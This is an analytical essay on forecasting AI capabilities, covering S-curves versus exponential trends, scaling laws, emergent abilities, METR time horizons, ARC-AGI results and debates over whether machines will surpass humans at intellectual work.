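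The estimate assumed that models would change only in size, but Minerva's gains came mostly from new methods. Anyone who remembered the number but not the assumption would have concluded that models were decades away from doing well on MATH.

### Why exponential and S-shaped growth look alike

Many quantities grow along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. They rise by a nearly constant percentage at first, and then slow down as they approach a ceiling. If x grows exponentially, then

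y = Kx / (K + x)

follows an S-curve with ceiling K. While x is much smaller than K, the bottom of the fraction is almost equal to K, and y is almost equal to x. With a ceiling of 100, the two develop like this:

| Exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 13.8 | 24.2 | 39.0 | 56.1 | 71.9 |

After four doublings, the gap between the curves is only 14%. If measurements can be off by a factor of two, nobody can reliably tell the curves apart until the S-curve is about halfway to its ceiling, which is also the inflection point, where growth in absolute terms begins to slow. The ceiling's height is even harder to estimate from early data, since curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 start out almost the same.

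Whether growth is exponential can depend on the scale, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially has to specify the measure. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post from August 2026, points out that Epoch AI's capability index rises in a nearly straight line while METR's time horizon shoots upwards, and that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. In the formula that converts one into the other, the horizon is an exponential function of the index, so a steady gain of 0.4 units a year on the index multiplies the horizon by about 4.4 every year.

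### What the scaling laws predict

The scaling laws are a better basis for extrapolation than a trend line fitted to results over time, because they relate a model's error to things developers choose. This error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An error of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of e⁻², or 13.5%.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that when text and training time are plentiful, the error of a model with N parameters is close to

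L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the error by 10^−0.076, which cuts it by 16%. They found similar laws for text and compute, and the law for compute held over more than seven powers of ten. Their formula has no floor, so it implies that a large enough model would eventually make no errors at all.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in 2022, in the formula behind Chinchilla. With their estimates for the constants, it is

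L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

for N parameters and D tokens. The 1.69 is the floor. For Gopher, the other two terms come to 0.05 and 0.25, so most of the avoidable error came from too little text.

OpenAI later used this kind of law to predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and according to its GPT-4 report, the prediction was accurate. Unlike a line drawn through benchmark records, this kind of forecast specifies what drives the improvement and gives a result that can be checked. But it still depends on a pattern that nobody can fully explain. Marcus was right to say in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in Nautilus, that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, not universal laws like gravity.

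#### From error to skill

Predicting a model's error correctly can still leave us with a poor idea of what the model can do. The table shows the results of DeepMind's formula for three models, based on their sizes and amounts of training text. GPT-3 was trained on different text, so its row shows the result for a model of that size trained the way DeepMind trained its models.

| Model | Calculated error | Typical probability of the right token | MMLU |
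|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 13.5% | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 13.6% | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 14.4% | 67.6% |

The step from Gopher to Chinchilla reduced the calculated error about six times as much as the step from GPT-3 to Gopher, but it raised the MMLU score only half as much. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's data in 2024 and got different constants, which lower the sixfold ratio to about three but don't remove the mismatch. The kind of text and the details of training clearly affect performance on exam questions, and a formula with only N and D leaves them out.

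The average error can also hide large improvements in specific skills. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy or depend on style and common facts, so a model could learn to carry digits correctly in long sums and its average error across all internet text would hardly change.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Results on MMLU fit this definition, since the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored no better than guessing but the largest did.

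In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If it only gets credit when all ten are right, its score is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
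|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

Steady improvement can look like a sudden jump when a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If each new model adds ten points of accuracy per digit, the first three get very few sums right and the fifth gets a third of them right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, much of the apparent jump became a gradual rise. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other checking whether the model's top choice is the right option.

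One reply is that people often care about the strict rule, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. If accuracy on each digit improves smoothly, forecasters can use that trend, but only if somebody measured it before the jump.

Later work supports parts of both positions. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their prediction error instead of their size. On several tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near the guessing level until the error fell below a threshold, even with scoring rules that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explained why multiple-choice scores are particularly hard to predict. The score depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options do not follow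 a simple trend.

The scoring rule probably explains many of the sudden jumps, but not all of them. Forecasters should avoid pass-or-fail scores near zero. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate on a subset of HumanEval, which still changes noticeably when the success rate is tiny. Its prediction, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was close. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes an Inverse Scaling Prize task on which earlier models got worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending the curve would have predicted the wrong direction.

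### What can bend a trend

Spending is the most obvious limit. Training compute has doubled roughly every six months, which multiplies it by about a thousand in five years. If the price of computation halves every two years, the cost of a training run still rises about 180-fold. A $10 million run would cost $1.8 billion after five years and more than $300 billion after ten. Developers can put off the problem by spending a larger share of their money on training, but not indefinitely.

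Training text may also run short. By DeepMind's rule, a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. A model trained with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute would need 140 trillion tokens, and if compute keeps growing at its usual pace, someone would be training that model in late 2028. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. Developers can reuse text or have models generate more, so these figures give reason to expect a shortage but don't establish when it would come.

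Some improvements can happen only once. On MATH, Minerva's additional mathematical training and majority voting account for nearly all of the rise from 6.9% to 50.3%. Anyone who extends a line through those two scores is assuming that researchers will find two more ideas that help as much in the following 15 months. Progress on any one test also has to slow near 100%, or earlier if the answer key contains mistakes, as MMLU's does.

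Events outside the field can also affect the trend. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern listed what could stop it after 2022. He thought a shortage of funding would mostly cause delays, because hardware would keep improving and developers could catch up later. He was more worried about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, since chip factories are easy to damage and hard to replace. He cited as a precedent the floods that hit hard-drive factories in Thailand, after which hard-drive prices never returned to their old trend.

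### What can lift one

New methods can raise progress above the extrapolated trend. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model. Developers train such models to work through a long chain of thought before they answer, whereas in 2022 users had to prompt models to reason step by step.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, looked for a change in pace on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted the next six months. This is a much better test than asking which curve best fits past results, because a flexible curve can fit them closely and still predict badly. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times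 as fast.

The three measures were Epoch AI's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests. All three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, which are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks that models get five attempts at without tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of results on it from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

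No analysis of scores from 2020 to 2022 could have predicted a break in the trend in 2024. Chain-of-thought prompting suggested that models might do better if they spent longer working through a problem, but not how much better or when.

### Is the growth exponential?

The most direct argument that the growth will level off concerns METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reanalysed 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would reach its inflection point only in the distant future, but Ge and colleagues fitted one with an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

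They also proposed a cause. In their second model, a system's time horizon is

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where "base" is the ability that comes from the original training and other tuning, and "reasoning" is the ability that comes from training on chains of thought. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. A model without reasoning training gets zero for the second ability. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can take off just as the base flattens, and the product keeps growing as if nothing had happened. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves goes on rising in this way until the last one bends, after which it levels off.

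In their fit, the base curve bends on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. They add that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could start a new rise, and that their model can't predict whether one will come. The forecast therefore assumes no further breakthroughs, and much of the disagreement is about whether there will be any.

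Ge and colleagues' evidence from how well the curves fit is weak. They compare the curves by the average squared error in the horizon itself, which is 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. In METR's unit of minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 5, 14 and 18 minutes. GPT-4's horizon is less than 5 minutes, so this measure depends almost entirely on the last few models, and how well a curve fits the years from 2019 to 2023 affects it little. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their two-part model has more parameters and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

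New results soon counted against the single S-curve. Its inflection point was in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling should be less than about seven hours, which is twice GPT-5's horizon on METR's current figures. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours. Scott Alexander made much the same point with a chart in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) and put the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The paper's version for ICML, a machine learning conference, nonetheless had a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the goal, according to its abstract, was still not to establish a rigorous forecast.

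The two-part model is harder to judge because its predictions differ from METR's exponential only from July 2026. METR said in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so if the measured horizon stopped rising, the cause could be either the models or the test.

Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports the more modest conclusion that the data are consistent with several futures. It used METR's newer results and tried four shapes for how ability grows over time, including one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. With steady exponential growth, models would complete half of all month-long tasks in September 2028. With one accelerating curve they would do so in November 2027, and with the ceiling they almost never would. For 125-year tasks, the dates from the exponential and that accelerating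 curve are more than two and a half years apart. A METR researcher objected that most of these shapes would fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2. A refit with all the models found that the shapes still fitted about equally well, but the older models produced a bend that none of the smooth curves followed well.

The data points themselves can also change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a penalty in its software had made each model's curve of success against task length slightly too shallow. Correcting this error lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

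For people who don't trust any model of the causes, Alexander suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In a simple version, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of s/(T + s) of ending within the next s years. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance (2/9) of an end within two. Counted from GPT-3, the trend was two and a half years old in November 2022, so the rule would have given a 29% chance of it ending within a year.

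This is more sensible than assuming that a curve will bend just when someone analyses it. But the answer depends on when the trend began and on whether reasoning models continue the old trend or start a new one. Alexander's other examples, such as official forecasts that kept underestimating solar power, are all cases of people predicting too early that a trend would level off. He mentions the speed record for aircraft, which did level off, but doesn't count how often trends level off or how often people predict it too early.

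### Grading two extrapolations from 2022

Gwern wrote his predictions around GPT-3's second anniversary and later added notes on how they turned out. He extrapolated confidently, writing that "the curves have not bent". The grades below are based on his notes where he left any, and otherwise on the public record.

| Prediction for 2022 to 2024 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | ChatGPT set off a race to do exactly that | Wrong |
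| Methods that have models write out their thinking or train on their own output will keep producing gains | He noted in 2025 that the gains had still not run out | Right |
| PaLM will remain the largest model that uses all its parameters for every token | No developer had announced a larger one by mid-2024, but several no longer gave sizes | Probably right |
| Video is the next medium that models will master | OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024 | Right |
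| Someone will get around to generating music | The companies Suno and Udio did | Right |
| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them, without special research | Nobody has shown this, and researchers moved to smaller models | Not borne out |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 | Doubtful |

Gwern calls the first of these his most important wrong prediction. He extrapolated the technical trend well but misjudged what companies would do with the technology. Several of his correct predictions were also easy to make, such as that Codex and InstructGPT "will keep getting better, of course". His most interesting guess, a tentative one, was that AI might make sudden progress in mathematics, because large language models, chains of thought and search were all improving together.

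Detailed forecasts tend to be less accurate for later years. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) judged 7 of 9 predictions totally correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. That is an impressive record for one person writing before ChatGPT, though one reviewer's grades are imprecise.

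The title of Marcus's essay, published on 10 March 2022, makes a much stronger claim than the text. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", perhaps approaching a point of diminishing returns. His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He gave no date or score, so strictly speaking no result could have proved him wrong.

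The essay's argument about reasoning held up poorly. Within four months, chain-of-thought prompting and Minerva had raised mathematics scores further than almost anyone expected, and much of the gain appeared only in large models. He had a better case on truthfulness, because larger models had not solved the problem. Chinchilla's gain, which DeepMind reported less than three weeks after the essay, came with more training text rather than a larger model.

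He also argued that predicting words better isn't the same as understanding, and that AI would need hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In late 2021, a program built on symbols had beaten the best neural networks by a score of three to one at NetHack, a dungeon game that creates a new map every time. Later systems that write and run computer code could count as hybrids, but so could many other systems, and the essay gives no test for deciding which ones do. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. The essay does make that claim, and the events of 2022 could not refute it. But readers who took the title as a forecast for the next year or two were badly misled.

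Marcus opened the essay with a failed extrapolation by an opponent, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. In 2016 Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because computers would obviously read scans better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, not one radiologist had lost their job to a machine. Hinton's forecast, unlike Marcus's, gave a date, so everyone can see that it was wrong.

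### How to state an extrapolation

1. Name the quantity, its scale and how to measure it. "The best published MMLU score, with majority votes allowed" will do. "AI capability" won't.
2. Give the window, meaning the dates and models behind the trend and how far ahead the forecast goes. Someone with two years of data should be very cautious about a forecast for ten years ahead.
3. State the assumed driver. If the forecast needs compute to keep doubling every six months, or researchers to keep finding methods as good as chain-of-thought prompting, write that down and check it separately.
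4. Give an interval that covers several plausible curves and starting points, and not only the scatter around one line. For 90% on MMLU, a forecast from October 2022 should have covered at least April 2023 to December 2024.
5. Say in advance what would refute it, and when to look. An MMLU record still below 80% at the end of 2023 would have contradicted both the straight line and the logit line.

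## Whether fast improvement implies machines that surpass humans at intellectual tasks

The rapid progress of 2020 to 2022 made it more likely that machines would surpass humans at intellectual tasks in general, but did not imply that they would. That inference also depends on what the tests represent and whether the method has limits, and three years of scores are weak evidence about both. Later results are better evidence. By September 2026, AI had outperformed people on many difficult tests, including one that measures how efficiently a player works out an unfamiliar game, but it still did worse than people at some longer and less clearly defined work.

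### The argument in premises

The argument needs four premises.

1. Models improved quickly on many intellectual tasks.
2. The improvement will continue past human level.
3. The tests represent intellectual work in general.
4. Nothing in that work lies beyond the method.

If all four claims are true, machines will surpass humans across intellectual work. The record from 2020 to 2022 is strong evidence that models improved quickly. It is only modest evidence that they would keep improving, because many curves fit such a short run of scores, and some of those curves flatten out below human level.

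The evidence is mixed on whether the tests represent intellectual work. Scores rose on exams, mathematics and programming at about the same time, which suggests a broad improvement. But nearly all of these tests used short questions whose answers a program could check. None measured whether a model could run a project for a month, decide which question was worth studying, or notice that a client had asked for the wrong thing.

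Results can refute a claim that a particular thing is impossible, but no number of successes can show that the method has no limits. The premise is bold if the method means training ever larger networks to predict text. It is much easier to believe if the method includes whatever AI companies invent next, but then the results of 2020 to 2022 are poor evidence for it, because they came before those inventions.

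### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that people who reason from early successes to human-level AI commit a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. They assume that the first programs were on a continuum that ends in true AI, so any improvement counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, and a graph of its height would show improvement, but nothing it learns about climbing will help it build a rocket.

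Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied this objection to recent systems, including GPT-3, which someone had called a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, drew on the history of AI. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists, attracted great enthusiasm in the 1980s, but they often failed in new situations because the specialists relied on common sense they had never written down.

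Mitchell thinks common sense is still the main obstacle. By this she means the basic knowledge infants have about space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to apply it to new situations. She also warns that the names of benchmarks mislead people. Machines had already beaten human scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines announced that computers now read better than people. The tests covered only narrow versions of question answering and language understanding, and models could often score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

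The objection shows that the inference is invalid, but the conclusion could still be true. We know the monkey will fail because we know how far away the moon is and how tall trees grow. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about intelligence, and Mitchell herself says it is debated whether larger networks and more data could produce real understanding. The comparison with earlier decades is also imperfect. A better chess program was no better at anything else, whereas the language models of 2020 to 2022 improved at many tasks at once, including some of the common-sense questions that critics had collected.

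In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement as things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines. Conversation stopped being a good example soon after ChatGPT came out the following year. Physical tasks are still difficult, and Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The conversation example matters more here because the question is about intellectual work.

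Mitchell also doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from the body, the emotions and social life. Models without bodies have since become good at exams, programming and conversation, so a body is evidently unnecessary for much intellectual work, though some may require one.

Sceptics have made poor predictions too. Dreyfus was right about a fallacy, but he was not a reliable judge of what machines would never do. He argued that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, mocked this as the best of Dreyfus's "curious arguments" in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Engineers have since built robots that play table tennis.

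### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a more specific objection to the tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. He argues that developers can raise a program's skill as much as they like, either by building in their own knowledge or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. Neither method requires the program to be good at learning something new.

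Chess is his main example. In the 1970s many people thought playing chess well required the whole range of rational thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, researchers found they had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thinking. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have a general ability to learn. We can't infer the same of a program that reached that level in a different way.

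An extreme case is a program that stores the right action for a huge number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one it has stored. With enough data it could play almost any game well, though it would have hardly any ability to generalise. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had something of this weakness. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

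Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out the weights, his formula starts from a required level of skill and averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system and its developer have prepared for. A system scores well if it masters very unfamiliar tasks with little knowledge and practice. By this standard, Minerva's improvement on MATH is weak evidence of intelligence, because Google achieved much of the gain by training the model on more mathematics.

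This is a strong objection to treating exam scores as a measure of general intelligence, but a weaker one to the prediction that machines will surpass humans at intellectual tasks. An employer who needs a contract checked may not care how much text the model was trained on. Margondai and colleagues report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Learning this way is very inefficient, but a company can train a model once and then run many copies. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if the task is the goal. His distinction matters most for work that keeps changing and for problems that nobody has solved before.

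The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition, but one speaker doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet also points out that human intelligence is fairly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. A machine could therefore surpass people at everything people do without being intelligent in some universal sense.

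### ARC-AGI

Chollet built a test around this distinction. Each puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles rely on basic ideas that people pick up very early, such as objects and counting, and because each has its own rule, memorised answers shouldn't help.

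Language models at first scored very low on the ARC-AGI test. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote for ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Over the same four years, models went from 44% to about 90% on MMLU. This is probably the clearest evidence that the gains of 2020 to 2022 did not include an ability that comes easily to most people.

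High scores don't necessarily require general intelligence. Programs that tried out many possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that a prize competition raised the best score on a private set of puzzles from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. By the end of that year, a large combination of competition entries, which few people would call a general intelligence, could reach 81%.

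Scores jumped in December 2024, when OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3. It scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The higher setting cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training. Some of the gain may have come from practice, which the test was supposed to rule out. But practice is unlikely to explain all of it, since the test puzzles were different and earlier models had done so badly. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle.

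Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and concluded that enlarging the models of 2019 to 2023 would not have been enough. In his view, those models could only retrieve and apply patterns they had stored, whereas o3 searched for new combinations of them while working on a puzzle. He admitted that this was speculation, because OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. If he is right, anyone who extrapolated from GPT-3 in 2022 was relying on an idea that did not yet exist. But researchers found it within about two years, so people who had expected a long wait were also wrong.

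| Version | What the solver does | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out a rule from pairs of grids | GPT-3 0%, GPT-4o 5% | o3 preview 87.5% (2024), Gemini 3.1 Pro 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Solves grid puzzles chosen to be harder for AI | Leading models under 5% | Best competition entry 24% (2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | Leading models at most 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) |

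*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports a score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, but that score came from a competition with strict limits on computation, and commercial models have since scored well above it. Margondai and colleagues report that 62% of 13,405 human attempts at ARC-AGI-2 tasks succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve all its tasks, it doesn't mean that each person can solve every task.

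#### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

The third version replaces the grids with short turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on action efficiency, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines as the number of moves a player needs to solve a game the first time they encounter it. An AI system beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people, averaged over all the private games. To measure human efficiency, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

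ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best scores for OpenAI's newest model were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model has to write notes and decide which ones to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

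Memory seems to explain much of the difference. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter but only 35.2% in the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness.

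Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that these scores came from different harnesses, a mistake TNW had also made. The right comparison between models uses the Standard harness for both, and the rise is then from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. For comparing a machine with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

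With that harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it says it was wrong. Anyone who took GPT-3's 0% as evidence of a deep limit should treat Astra's result as strong evidence against one.

Astra's high score doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's full sense. The measure counts moves within a game, but not the training beforehand or the computation between moves. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many other games, which would add to the prior knowledge and experience in Chollet's formula. ARC Prize does not call Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*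 adds that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. That is a reasonable worry about Astra's score, but it applies equally to earlier models' low scores.

### Reliability and understanding

Marcus's complaints about unreliability and lack of understanding are also relevant to the wider argument. His call for hybrid systems is similar to a claim about structure in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People who understand "the cup is on the spoon" can also understand "the spoon is on the cup", but nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this ability.

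The paper treats neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC puzzles as support for this view. That was good evidence in 2022 but is much weaker now. A defender can reply that reasoning models succeed on these puzzles only because developers have added something to the original networks, which may be partly true. But the objection is then about how developers will reach human level rather than whether they will.

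The point about reliability is stronger, especially for long tasks. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a task of 100 independent steps only 37% of the time. A low error rate can thus make a model useless for a long project even if it does very well on short questions. But the problem can shrink quickly as the error rate falls: at 99.9% per step, the model succeeds 90% of the time.

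People also make mistakes, but they often notice them. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models stated confidence of 80–100% whether or not they were right. They also describe Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business, in which every model tested went off course in some runs and never recovered. These results date from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may do better, but they show a weakness that a test with separate short questions would miss.

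Whether any of this counts as a lack of understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If it means handling new cases reliably, then we can measure it, and models have gained a good deal of it. If it means something more than performance, a machine might lack it and still do better work than people, which is all that the argument about surpassing humans requires.

### Limits in principle

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go much further than Marcus. They argue that human-level general intelligence in a computer is impossible, whatever method its developers choose. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

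1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. To give a computer the same ability, someone would need a mathematical model that captures how that system behaves.
3. Nobody can build an adequate model, because complex systems of this kind keep changing and respond differently in different contexts.

Language is one of their main examples. In a conversation, each remark can change what the speakers want and what their next words will mean, so data from past conversations can't fully represent the next one.

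The weak step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the claim that a computer needs a model of the brain to match what the brain does. Few people would deny that brains are complex, or that an exact simulation is far off, but Deep Blue had no such model. Language models learn from what people have written, and they need only produce useful answers, not the exact words that a particular person would have said. Landgrebe and Smith's book came out about three months before ChatGPT. A chatbot that converses well doesn't refute their mathematical argument, since they could say that it still hasn't mastered conversation. But it does suggest that a machine can do much of what people do in conversation without the model of the brain that they consider impossible.

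Their argument is also weak when it compares machines with humans. Some systems, such as a national economy over thirty years, may be too complex for any computer to predict well, but people can't predict them well either. That shared limit doesn't prevent machines from being better than humans.

### The case from generality and scale

Three arguments support the view that fast improvement points to machines that surpass humans at intellectual tasks. One general method had improved at exams, mathematics and programming at the same time. The improvement was known to come from more computation, which companies could keep buying for some years. The human brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, so there is no obvious reason why a computer could not.

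Ajeya Cotra, the analyst at Open Philanthropy, had turned this case into numbers. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would take to train a network about as powerful as the brain, and when someone would be able to afford it. She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Roose explains the term as AI good enough to cause large-scale economic and social change, such as eliminating most white-collar knowledge jobs. In 2022 she raised the figure to 35%, with a 50% chance by 2040. In odds, the change for 2036 was

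(0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 3

so she had come to think the event about three times as likely, relative to its not happening.

According to Roose, Cotra cited the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3, but that was only part of her reasoning. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered her threshold for what AI would need to do. She had previously imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly in science. She now thought automating most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers would be enough, because this would greatly speed up the development of better AI.

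Cotra had also decided that such a system would not have to learn new skills efficiently, which made it cheaper to train. This largely avoids Chollet's objection, since a system that learns inefficiently could still, with a great deal of training, write the code for its successor. The progress itself came further down her list. She had already thought it 80% likely that scaling up the techniques of 2020 would work, so two more years without a serious obstacle only modestly increased her confidence. She thought the benchmark results that exceeded forecasts justified some change, but was unsure how much. She also corrected an error that had made computation look nearly ten times too expensive.

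Cotra's 35% is therefore poor evidence that progress from 2020 to 2022 implied much by itself. It also isn't a forecast that machines will surpass humans at every intellectual task, because on her revised view AI could transform the economy while people were still better at learning new skills.

Readers raised good objections at the time. One argued that automating the researchers might not help much without more computers, because experiments also need computing power. He wrote that the record results on MATH and MMLU had combined fairly simple techniques with massive computation. Another expected governments to step in before AI took over most management decisions. Cotra herself acknowledged that she might be biased, because most of her friends expected AI to arrive soon and she spent much more time imagining fast progress than slow progress.

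In her later forecasts, she was still fairly cautious about the near term. For 2026, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research and development and a 5% chance of AI that dominates top human experts.

### Surveys of experts

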